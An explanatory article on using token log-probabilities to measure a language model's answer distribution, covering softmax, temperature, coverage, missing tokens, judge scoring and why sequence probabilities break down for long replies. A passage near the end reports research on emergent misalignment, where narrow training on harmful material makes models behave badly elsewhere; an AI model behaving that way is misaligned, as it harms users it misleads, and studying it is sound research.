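# Token log-probabilities as a measure of a language model's answer distribution, and where they fail for long outputs

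## What a token probability is and what "answer distribution" means

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of a word. At each position in its output, the model uses the preceding text to calculate a probability for every token it knows. When each possible answer to a question is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, one calculation gives the probability of every answer, but no single calculation does this for answers that are a paragraph long. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to measure a model's opinions, biases or uncertainty.

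### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can use, which the developer fixes before training. Vocabulary sizes vary widely. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for gpt-oss and 32,768 for Mistral Large 2. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words take several. In OpenAI's programming guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a 72-word reply about the longest word in English takes 95 tokens. Punctuation and the 45-letter name of a lung disease account for much of the difference.

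The running example below is a question adapted from a World Values Survey item that Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) put to language models in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*.

```
How important is family in your life?
A. Very important
B. Fairly important
C. Not very important
D. Not at all important
Reply with one letter only.
Answer:
```

After processing this text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it as

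P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator of the model chooses. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 1, a lead of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely as its rival.

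Suppose the logits for the four letters are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and every other token scores so low that its share is negligible. The probabilities at three temperatures are then:

| Option | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Log-probability (at T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 50.9% | −0.36 |
| B | 3 | 11.9% | 25.6% | 30.9% | −1.36 |
| C | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 11.4% | −3.36 |
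| D | 0 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 6.9% | −4.36 |

Lowering the temperature T sharpens the distribution, and raising it flattens it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that all the probability moves to the most likely token as T approaches zero, and that every token becomes equally likely as T grows without bound. At T = 1, the model's distribution is unchanged. Temperature alone never removes a token, because every token keeps some positive probability.

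The last column gives the log-probability, or "logprob", which is the natural logarithm of the probability at T = 1. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means 50%, −2.3 means 10% and −4.6 means 1%. Every further step of −2.3 divides the probability by ten. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a small model, gpt-4o-mini, classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. The category "Art" received a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.23%, and "Sports" received −4.278, or 1.39%. Logarithms are also convenient for longer strings, because a long string's tiny probability comes from multiplying many numbers, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition.

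### How a model writes

The model predicts one token at a time. To produce a longer text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text so far and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Each prediction therefore depends on the question and on the tokens already picked.

A system can pick the next token in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. In the family example it returns A every time, so the output doesn't show that B had a probability of 25.6%. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it returns B about one time in four. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes how sampling from the full vocabulary occasionally draws a very unlikely token, and the text can degenerate. Many systems therefore exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps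 only the k likeliest tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. As a result, the distribution a text comes from can differ from the one its log-probabilities describe.

The log-probabilities also vary slightly when the same prompt is sent again. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log-probability of a given next token fluctuated around an average. They attributed this to other users' requests, which the servers process in the same batch, and to differences in hardware and software between servers.

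### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. A reasoning model is trained to write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes all three kinds from the Allen Institute for AI: a Base model first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, an Instruct model that replies directly, and a Think model that writes out its steps first.

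These kinds of training push the probabilities in different directions. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that a base model's training favours probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs in text. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, which scores individual responses, so the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring response. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

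Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among options with stated odds. They made 200 separate calls for each task and compared the resulting counts with those odds using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The base model of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute family, already sampled imperfectly, with an average distance of 0.236. Each of the three later training stages made it worse, raising the distance to 0.321, 0.411 and then 0.442.

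When asked to return A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-4o, an instruction-tuned model, returned A in all 200 calls. A higher temperature would not help much. On some of the tasks, the top two logits were 14 or more apart, which at T = 1 makes the second most likely token less than a millionth as likely as the top one. By the softmax formula, a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 needs a temperature near 17, and the service allows at most 2.

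### The answer distribution

The answer distribution is how often a model would give each possible answer if someone asked it the same question many times, each time in a new conversation and under the same settings. The settings include the temperature, any cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens, and the exact prompt, including the order of the options. The three temperature columns in the table above are three answer distributions from the same set of logits. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) formalizes this idea as a random variable with one possible value for each answer choice.

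When an answer is one token, sampled at T = 1 without truncation, the answer distribution is the model's next-token distribution, so one prediction gives all of it. One prediction is not enough for an answer of many tokens, because a great many strings can express the same answer.

The answer distribution is easy to confuse with the probability that each answer is correct or the share of people who would choose it. All three can be written as percentages over the same list of options, but the numbers are often very different.

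Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to separate the first pair. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model must predict the next toss. Always predicting heads is right 60% of the time, while predicting heads in 60% of attempts and tails in the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model trained for accuracy should therefore always answer "heads", and its answer distribution should be 100/0 even if it has an excellent estimate of the coin's bias. It would be a mistake to read that 100% as the chance of heads.

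OpenAI's guide includes a less clear-cut example, in which a model answers "True" or "False" to whether a short article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer a given question. For two questions that the article only partly covers, the model assigned 99.14% probability to "False" for one and 99.59% to "True" for the other. The guide notes that such a probability measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is right.

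Researchers commonly find that instruction-tuned models put more probability on their answers than their accuracy warrants, and call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend conclude that this is a category error, because probability and accuracy "were never supposed to coincide". Their argument shows that training for good answers gives no general reason to expect a match. It doesn't establish how close the match is in practice for a given model and type of question, which calibration tests try to measure by comparing probabilities with the rate of correct answers. Calibration doesn't apply to the family question, because none of its options is correct.

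A model's answer distribution is also distinct from the distribution of human opinion. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 80% believed the Earth is round, 10% believed it is flat, and 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced those shares would represent the population accurately, but it would say the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single answer that reports the disagreement.

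Models do not reliably reproduce the distribution of answers in a human population. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with American respondents on 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys. The typical mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Tuning on human feedback tended to widen the mismatch. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, put more than 99% of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. Those models are now old, but newer work finds similar errors. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) compared a model's average probabilities with survey results for 26 combinations of question, group and background information. Some of the probabilities were close to the human shares and others were far off.

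### Why the whole distribution is worth having

The most likely answer alone leaves out most of the information in a prediction. Two models can both answer "very important" to the family question when one gives that answer a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Researchers who study opinions and bias are often trying to measure that difference. To test whether models simulate some countries' populations better than others, Jian and colleagues needed a full set of percentages to compare with the survey for each of 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. They found that models simulated people from wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a benchmark built on the same principle. On its version of the family question, Google's PaLM-62b put most of its probability on "very important" and spread small amounts over the other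 answers.

A system that sorts news articles can use these probabilities to decide which headlines to file automatically. OpenAI suggests filing those with a probability above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. For the reasons above, engineers need to check the threshold against real outcomes.

Log-probabilities can also reveal changes in a model that are not visible in its text. Chauvin and colleagues used them to test whether a company has changed the model behind its service without saying so. They send a one-letter prompt and request one token of output, repeat this a few times to average out random variation, and test whether the average log-probabilities have changed. On small open models, the test could detect a change as small as one further training step. They estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two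 methods that compare written output.

The alternative to reading token probabilities is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. This follows the definition of the answer distribution directly, needs no access to the model's internals, and works for answers of any length, provided someone can decide which replies count as the same answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used this method to compare 105 models, many of them closed, by asking each model 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' pooled answers were more concentrated than people's.

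Eight calls are enough for a pooled result like that, but they give little information about one model's rarer answers. The standard error of a counted share p after n calls is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 calls, an option whose true share is 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An option with a true share of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of that share takes about 9,900 calls. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) included a choice among 300 airports, where counting would have required thousands of calls for each distribution. Reading the probabilities instead would have taken 300 to 900 runs of the model per distribution, because airport codes can span several tokens.

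Sampled answers and first-token probabilities can agree very well when a question has four lettered options. Jian and colleagues drew 100 replies per prompt at temperature 1 and compared how often each option was chosen with the probability of its letter at the first token. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the average similarity was 0.980 and the median 0.996. The lowest average for any model was 0.960. The prompts favoured agreement because each included three worked examples answered with a single letter. Jian and colleagues limit their conclusion to fixed-option survey questions, excluding open-ended answers and complex reasoning.

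## Reading a distribution over options from a single prediction

Researchers usually use the first-token method to get a model's answer distribution for a multiple-choice question. They write the prompt so that the next token should be an option label, such as A, B, C or D, then read the probability of each label at the first position of the reply, without the model having to write anything. The family question suits this method because it asks for one letter and ends with "Answer:".

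### The procedure

1. End the prompt at the point where the label has to come next. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, end theirs with "Among A to D, the answer is:".
2. Run the model once and take the log-probability of every token that stands for a label.
3. Convert the log-probabilities to probabilities with the exponential function, and add up the variants of each label, such as "A" with and without a space in front.
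4. Add up the probabilities of all the labels. This total is the coverage, and it should be recorded.
5. Divide each label's probability by the coverage, so that the results sum to one.

The variants in step 3 exist because most vocabularies have separate tokens for a letter with and without a leading space. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a leading space is token 423. The two tokens are separate outcomes that express the same answer, so their probabilities can be added. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies this to a model that gives a YES or NO verdict on a piece of reasoning. It sums the probabilities of all tokens that mean YES, does the same for NO, and divides the YES total by the sum of both totals.

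Taking only the most likely variant of each label can distort the result. Suppose "A" has a probability of 40%, "A" with a space has 25%, and "B" has 35% with no variants. Adding the two variants gives A 65%, while keeping only the larger one gives A 40 out of 75, or 53%.

The space before the label also matters in step 1. A prompt can end with "Answer:", so that the label token includes the space, or with "Answer: ", so that the label token is only the letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on 15 open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 fields, every model scored higher when the label token included the space, though the difference was not statistically significant for two of them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and a Qwen model replaced a Llama model in first place. The largest gain on any test was just over 11 points.

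A likely reason is that the space and the D in "Answer: D" normally form a single token, so a prompt that ends in a separate space gives the model an unfamiliar token sequence. With numbered options, where the tokenizer always separates the space from the digit, the Llama model scored 62.2% whether or not the prompt ended in a space.

### Coverage

Suppose a model returns log-probabilities of −0.36, −1.61, −2.81 and −3.51 for the four answer letters in the family question. The corresponding probabilities sum to 0.988, so rescaling them to sum to 1 barely changes them. Now suppose another model gives the letters probabilities in the same ratios but puts 98% of its probability on tokens that are not labels.

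| Option | Log-probability, high coverage | Probability | Log-probability, low coverage | Probability | Rescaled (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.36 | 0.698 | −4.26 | 0.0141 | 0.706 |
| B | −1.61 | 0.200 | −5.51 | 0.0040 | 0.202 |
| C | −2.81 | 0.060 | −6.71 | 0.0012 | 0.061 |
| D | −3.51 | 0.030 | −7.41 | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Coverage | | 0.988 | | 0.020 | |

The last column is the same for both models, but one nearly always answers with a letter and the other does so once in 50 replies. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study publishes only the rescaled numbers.

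Some software never computes the coverage. Ok and Lee apply the softmax function to only the logits of the four letters. This gives the same result as step 5 because the sum over the whole vocabulary cancels out of the ratio. They prefer this to letting the model write a reply, since written replies are hard to parse and may contain no valid answer. The drawback is that a model that would never have given a valid answer still gets a neat distribution over the four options.

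A rescaled share is a conditional probability: how often the model answers A, given that its reply starts with a valid label. An experimenter who asked the question repeatedly and threw away every reply that didn't start with a label would arrive at the same number. In the low-coverage case this means throwing away 49 replies out of 50. Those discarded replies may still choose an option, for example by opening with "I would say" and getting to the letter later. If c is the coverage and r is the rescaled share of A, then the share of all replies that choose A lies between

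c·r and c·r + (1 − c)

The width of this range is 1 − c. For the high-coverage model, the range for A is 69.8% to 71.0%. For the low-coverage model, it is 1.4% to 99.4%, so the reading gives almost no information about what the model would answer if allowed to write freely.

Low coverage is common in practice. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) lists the five likeliest tokens at each position of a reply that was meant to contain a quality score. At the first position, "Score" has a log-probability of −0.26, or 77%, and a pair of asterisks that starts bold type has 22%. The only digit among the five is "3", at −7.38, or 0.06%. Rescaling the visible digits at that position would give "3" a probability of 100%, even though the model was about to write "Score" and a colon before the number.

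*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick, ran into the same problem with a small Qwen model. With the model's reasoning section closed, the most likely first token was "Sure" at 40.7%, followed by "Let" at 19.2% and "I" at 7.1%.

Researchers disagree about how much coverage is enough. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* excludes results with coverage below 0.0001, on the grounds that rounding errors determine the shape of the distribution below that point. This cutoff limits rounding errors but still leaves the results hard to interpret, because at a coverage of 0.0001 the range above is almost 100 points wide. Santurkar and colleagues treated coverage as a necessary check on their survey results and considered it reasonable for their nine models, at 30% or more on average. At 30%, the range is 70 points wide. Models tuned on human feedback had much higher coverage than the others.

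Their calculation also leaves out the option to refuse, which Pew's surveys record, because refusal has no place on a scale from "very good" to "very bad". Human respondents refused 1.5% of the time, while one base model, j1-grande, put 21% of its probability on refusing. As with low coverage, the rescaled numbers don't show how much probability was left out.

An experimenter can often raise coverage by changing the prompt. It helps to ask for a single letter, or to include worked examples that end in one. Some systems let the experimenter write the opening of the reply, such as "The answer is", so that only the label remains. The experimenter can also let the model write and then take the probabilities at the position where the label appears. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) does this for models that rate answers about images on a scale from 1 to 5. The models write an explanation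 first, which contains other digits, as in "Step 2", so the software searches for the text "Score:" and reads the probabilities of the first rating digit after it. In a manual check of 300 outputs, the software had found the right position every time. However, the resulting distribution depends on the explanation that the model happened to write.

### Why the reading is exact for a one-token answer

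When an answer is a single token, the probability that the model answers A is the probability that the next token is A. A single prediction gives this probability directly, while repeated sampling at temperature 1 without truncation can only estimate it.

Counting replies is much less precise than the first-token method. If the true share of A is 70%, the standard error for 100 replies is 4.6 percentage points, so the count will usually fall between 61 and 79. An experimenter needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing an answer with a true share of 0.1% at least once. The same answer has a log-probability of −6.9 in the first-token method, which is as easy to read as any other.

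Reading each distribution from a single prediction saves a lot of computation in large surveys. Jian and colleagues asked each model 160 questions for each of 2,420 demographic groups, which took about 387,000 predictions per model. Sampling 100 replies per question for each group would have required about 39 million replies per model.

For the reading to match what the model would answer in use, several conditions have to hold:

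- Each label is a single token. In OpenAI's example with news headlines, the model classified a story about a mayor as "Politics", and the second likeliest token was "Polit", a fragment that can begin the same word. Its probability was negligible there, but a long label can lose more to such alternative spellings.
- The label comes first and the reply ends after it. The token "A" can also start a sentence such as "A family matters to most people", and a reading at the first position counts this as a vote for option A.
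- Coverage is close to one.
- The model does not reason before it answers. Reasoning text changes the input to the final prediction, so the probabilities before and after it can differ widely.
- The temperature and any truncation are the same as in use.
- The prompt is the same too, down to its layout. Ok and Lee found that moving a reading passage from before the question to after the options lowered average accuracy by about 15 points across 21 models.

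In the high-coverage example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises A from 70.6% to 91.6% and lowers D from 3.0% to 0.2%. Nucleus sampling with a total of 0.95 keeps A, B and C, whose probabilities sum to 0.958, and removes D. A user of that system would never see D, although its log-probability of −3.51 is not unusually low. Researchers usually leave such settings out when they want to describe the model itself. *JET* (2026), for instance, computes probabilities over the full vocabulary without temperature rescaling or truncation. To describe a product, researchers have to apply its settings to the probabilities first.

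The rescaled distribution is exact at any coverage when the software blocks every token except the labels, because the software then samples from that distribution. The low-coverage model would then answer A in 70.6% of replies, but those replies may not resemble what the model would otherwise have written.

When all these conditions hold, the reading gives the exact probability that the model picks each letter. The model may still favour certain letters regardless of which options they stand for, and instruction-tuned models that are free to write sometimes choose a different option from the one indicated by their most likely first token.

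### When only the likeliest tokens are visible

With an open model, anyone can read the probability of every token. Commercial services that return log-probabilities show only the most likely tokens at each position, often 20, so an unlikely option may be missing.

A missing option still has a known range. Its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely visible token, or it would have been on the list. It also cannot exceed the probability left over after adding up all the visible tokens. Its lowest possible value is zero, for practical purposes. So, with p_min for the smallest visible probability and r for the remainder,

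0 ≤ P(missing option) ≤ min(p_min, r)

Suppose the list contains A at 90%, B at 6%, C at 2%, and 17 other tokens that total 1.5%, the least likely of them at 0.02%. D is not in the list. All the unlisted tokens together have the remaining 0.5%, but D can have at most 0.02%, or it would be in the list, so its exact probability hardly matters.

Researchers have used different rules to assign D a single probability. Santurkar and colleagues use the upper bound, here 0.02%. Jian and colleagues adapt that rule for lists of 20 tokens. They divide the remainder equally among the missing options, cap each share at the probability of the least likely visible *option*, and rescale everything to sum to one. In the example, the cap is C's 2%, so D receives the whole remainder of 0.5%. This is 25 times the highest value D could have, because the cap is based only on the visible options and not on the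 other 17 visible tokens. The absolute error is small here because the remainder is small, but it could matter more for a model that spreads its probability over many tokens.

Jian and colleagues call their rule an approximation and note that it does not bound the true probability of several missing options. When no option has a usable probability, they assign all the options equal shares. A model about to write "Sure" would then look the same as one evenly divided on the question.

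*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* instead assigns a fixed probability of 0.00001 to any rating missing from the 20 tokens that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returns. This can also be too high. In one of OpenAI's headline-classification examples, the most likely token has a log-probability that rounds to 0.0, and the next has −18.75, which is a probability of less than one in a hundred million. Any token missing from that list must be even less likely, so the fixed value would be over a thousand times too large.

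Such differences hardly affect an average, but they can dominate a measure that uses logarithms or ratios of small probabilities. It is safer to calculate the result twice, once with the missing option at zero and once at its upper bound, and to report both if they differ.

### Numbers with more than one digit

Many questions ask for a number, and a number may take more than one token. Some tokenizers have a single token for "23", while others produce "2" and then "3". In the latter case the experimenter has to multiply:

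P("23") = P("2" first) × P("3" next, given "2")

The answer "2" needs separate treatment because the token "2" also begins 20 to 29. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) counts a single digit as a complete answer only when the end-of-reply token follows it. Suppose the first token is "2" with probability 60%, and the next is then "3" with probability 50%, "0" with probability 20% and the end-of-reply token with probability 25%. The answer "23" then has a probability of 30%, "20" has 12% and "2" has 15%. If the end-of-reply token were ignored, the answer "2" would appear to have a probability of 60%.

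When a number is split into separate digits, reading the distribution takes more than one prediction. If the model writes "23", the service returns the probabilities of the alternatives to "3" after "2", but not of the digits that could have followed a "1". To get those, the experimenter has to run the model again with "1" already in place. Montero-Porras and colleagues left out one large Qwen model because its provider limited this kind of request.

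In their experiments, seven models played one-round games in which four players share a resource, and each model chose how many units to take, from 0 to 30. Some prompts included a number that was already filled in, and the researchers measured how much probability that number gained compared with a prompt that had no number filled in. When 26 was filled in, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave it a probability of 27% if told the value was pre-selected and could be changed, and 88% if told the value had been pre-filled and the player could keep it or choose another. Without the full distribution, the researchers would have needed many replies to estimate the change in probability, because each reply shows only whether the model took 26.

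The researchers requested the five most likely tokens at each position and defined coverage as the total probability of the valid answers among them. They excluded results with coverage below 0.90 from analyses that need the whole distribution, and did not fill in the missing probability for any result. By the range given earlier, the probability of any one answer in the remaining results is uncertain by at most 10 percentage points.

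They acknowledge that the rule favors models that put nearly all their probability on one number. A model that spreads its probability over many numbers can fail even if it always gives a valid answer. If 31 numbers were equally likely and each was a single token, a list of five would cover only 16% of the probability. Excluding such cases makes the models' answers look more concentrated than they are. The problem disappears when the game allows only 0, 15 and 30, since all three fit in the list.

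### Average ratings from a model used as a judge

Researchers often use one model to rate the output of another, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. The likeliest rating is a coarse measure. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, observed that one rating, such as 3, often dominates, and that models give whole numbers even when asked for decimals. Many texts of different quality therefore end up with the same score. They proposed weighting each rating by its probability:

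score = Σ p(s) × s

where s runs over the possible ratings. A judge with 70% on 3 and 30% on 4 gives a score of 3.3, which separates the text from one where the judge has 95% on 3.

On a set of news summaries, this raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. But Kendall's tau, a second measure of rank agreement, fell from 0.446 to 0.418 for GPT-4. The researchers attribute the fall to the many ties among whole-number scores, which they believe give those scores an unfair advantage on tau.

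GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so they were estimated from 20 samples. That gives a rough estimate of the whole distribution, since the estimated share of an option with a true share of 70% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Twenty samples are adequate for an average, and in the example with ratings of 3 and 4, the standard error of the mean score is 0.1.

Later work supports using averages. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean rating consistently beat the most likely one, whether the judge rated texts one at a time, in pairs or in lists. The advantage shrank when the judge reasoned first, because its distribution was then often so concentrated on one rating that the mean nearly equaled it. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) found that probability-weighted scores usually did better, but that no rating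 scale was reliably best across judges and datasets.

AI safety researchers use the same technique to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) demonstrated the effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), most later studies have kept the original scoring scheme, in which a judge rates free-form replies for alignment and coherence, and replies are classed as misaligned using fixed thresholds. Results are sensitive to the choice of judge and thresholds.

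In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates each reply from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. Each score is the sum of the possible ratings, each multiplied by its token's probability. For example, if "30" has a probability of 60% and "40" has a probability of 40%, the score is 34. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

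The first-token method is harder to use on a scale of 0 to 100 than on a scale of 1 to 5. Each number has to be a single token, or the probabilities of its digits have to be multiplied as above. A list of 20 tokens can also show at most 20 of the 101 possible ratings. The formula as written does not divide by coverage, so any probability on words lowers the sum. If the judge puts 80% of its probability on "35" and the rest on words, the sum is 28, which moves the reply from above the threshold to below it. Dividing 28 by the coverage of 0.8 gives 35.

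Whether a reply passes the threshold can also depend on whether researchers use the mean rating or the most likely one. If a judge puts 60% probability on "20" and 40% on "50", the mean is 32, which passes, but the most likely rating is 20, which counts as misaligned.

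## Why the arithmetic breaks down for explanations

When a tokenizer splits "23" into two digits, computing the probability of that answer takes one multiplication. An explanation takes hundreds, which software can still do exactly. But the result is the probability of one specific string, and researchers usually want to know how often a model reaches a certain conclusion in any wording.

### The product rule

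For a prompt x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the sequence probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The log-probability of the reply is therefore the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Priced Guidance* (2026) notes that the probability of writing the string and then stopping includes one more factor, for the token that marks the end.

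The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. The table shows this probability for three values of the geometric mean probability per token.

| Tokens in the reply | 0.8 per token | 0.9 per token | 0.97 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.002 |

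If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 200-token explanation has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Even at 0.97 per token, the model would write that exact text only about once in 440 attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 50-token passage needs about 0.87 per token to have a probability of one in a thousand. By the same formula, a 200-token passage needs about 0.97.

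No list of candidate explanations can therefore have meaningful coverage. Suppose a researcher writes a million different explanations of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Their total coverage is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The true share of any conclusion could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, by the range given earlier for low coverage.

Rescaling the probabilities of long explanations to sum to 1 gives extreme and unstable results. Suppose two 200-token explanations reach opposite conclusions, and their geometric mean token probabilities are 0.80 and 0.76. The first is about 28,500 times as likely as the second, so it gets 99.996% of the rescaled probability. A few unusual word choices could account for the difference.

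A model could reach the same conclusion in every conversation and never write the same explanation twice, so a tiny sequence probability does not mean that the model is uncertain about its conclusion.

### One answer in many wordings

The probability of an answer is the sum over all the strings that express it:

P(answer | x) = Σ P(y | x)

The first-token method uses the same sum. The sum has only a few terms when the answer is a single letter, such as "A" with and without a leading space, but an enormous number when the answer is an explanation.

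A model's most probable string can express an answer that is less probable overall than another. Suppose someone asks a model "Is family the most important thing in your life?" and it has only nine possible replies.

| Reply | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "No, my work comes first." | 0.2 | No |
| "Yes, nothing matters more to me." | 0.1 | Yes |
| Seven other wordings of "yes" | 0.1 each | Yes |

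The most likely string is a "no", even though the model answers "yes" in 80% of conversations, because the probability of "yes" is split among different wordings. Researchers call this surface form competition. It also affects short option texts, such as "very important" and "fairly important".

The splitting also distorts measures of uncertainty. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and the natural logarithm of n when n outcomes are equally likely. Over the nine strings, the entropy is 2.16, almost as high as if all nine were equally likely. Over the two answers, it is 0.50, lower than the 0.69 of a fair coin. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) criticizes entropy over raw strings because superficial variation in wording inflates it.

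They also describe answers that are neither equivalent nor in conflict. For example, "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the other way round. Someone has to decide whether these count as one answer before adding up any probabilities, and the token probabilities don't determine that.

Longer texts can reach the same result in very different ways. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, sampled 100 solutions to one mathematics problem from a small Qwen model and grouped them by meaning into ten clusters. The 22 correct solutions were spread across nine of the clusters. The probability of any single correct solution would have been a poor measure of how often the model solved the problem.

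Repeated sampling avoids the need to add up the probabilities of individual strings. The share of sampled replies that answer "yes" estimates the total probability of every wording of "yes", including wordings nobody thought to list, even when each string has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, the share also averages over the different chains.

### Long and short replies

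Each additional token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below one, so longer strings tend to have lower probabilities. A 10-token reply at 0.8 per token has a probability of 10.7%, while a 40-token reply at 0.9 per token has a probability of 1.5%. The short reply is about seven times as likely, although the model assigned a higher probability to each token in the long one.

This is correct for the two strings, but it doesn't show which conclusion the model is more likely to give. A conclusion that takes 40 tokens to express can usually be worded in many more ways than a shorter one, and its probability is divided among those wordings.

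The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides a string's log-probability by its number of tokens. Converting the result back to a probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the inverse of that mean is the perplexity. In the example, length normalisation reverses the order, with the long reply scoring 0.9 and the short one 0.8.

The normalised numbers no longer form a probability distribution. Suppose all nine replies about family are 10 tokens long. Taking the tenth root turns 0.2 into 0.851 and 0.1 into 0.794, and the nine results sum to 7.2. Rescaling them to sum to one gives "no" 11.8% instead of the correct 20%.

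For strings of equal length, this is the same as applying a temperature of 10 to whole replies, and the distortion grows with length. If the nine replies were 100 tokens long with the same probabilities as before, "no" would get 11.2%, almost exactly one ninth. The result would then depend mainly on how many wordings of each answer the researcher listed.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) acknowledges that its uncertainty score loses its original mathematical interpretation after length normalisation, because the normalised values are no longer the probabilities with which the model samples its responses. The paper still recommends normalisation for long answers because their raw probabilities become very small.

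Averaging also hides single tokens that matter. Suppose 199 tokens of an explanation have a probability of 0.99 each, and one token, a "not" that reverses the conclusion, has a probability of 0.001. That token makes the string about a thousand times less likely but lowers the average log-probability only from −0.010 to −0.045.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows a similar effect with a copying task. The researchers compared a sequence that the model could usually continue correctly with one that it tended to get wrong. As the sequences grew longer, their perplexities converged, even though the model's chance of continuing the harder one correctly fell sharply.

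Averages can also favour long replies, because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. Shi and colleagues measured this by generating 100 answers to each of 1,500 reasoning problems. After the 20th token, the mean log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens. It also rose within sentences, by about 0.08 for every five tokens after a punctuation mark. The increase must eventually level off, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero.

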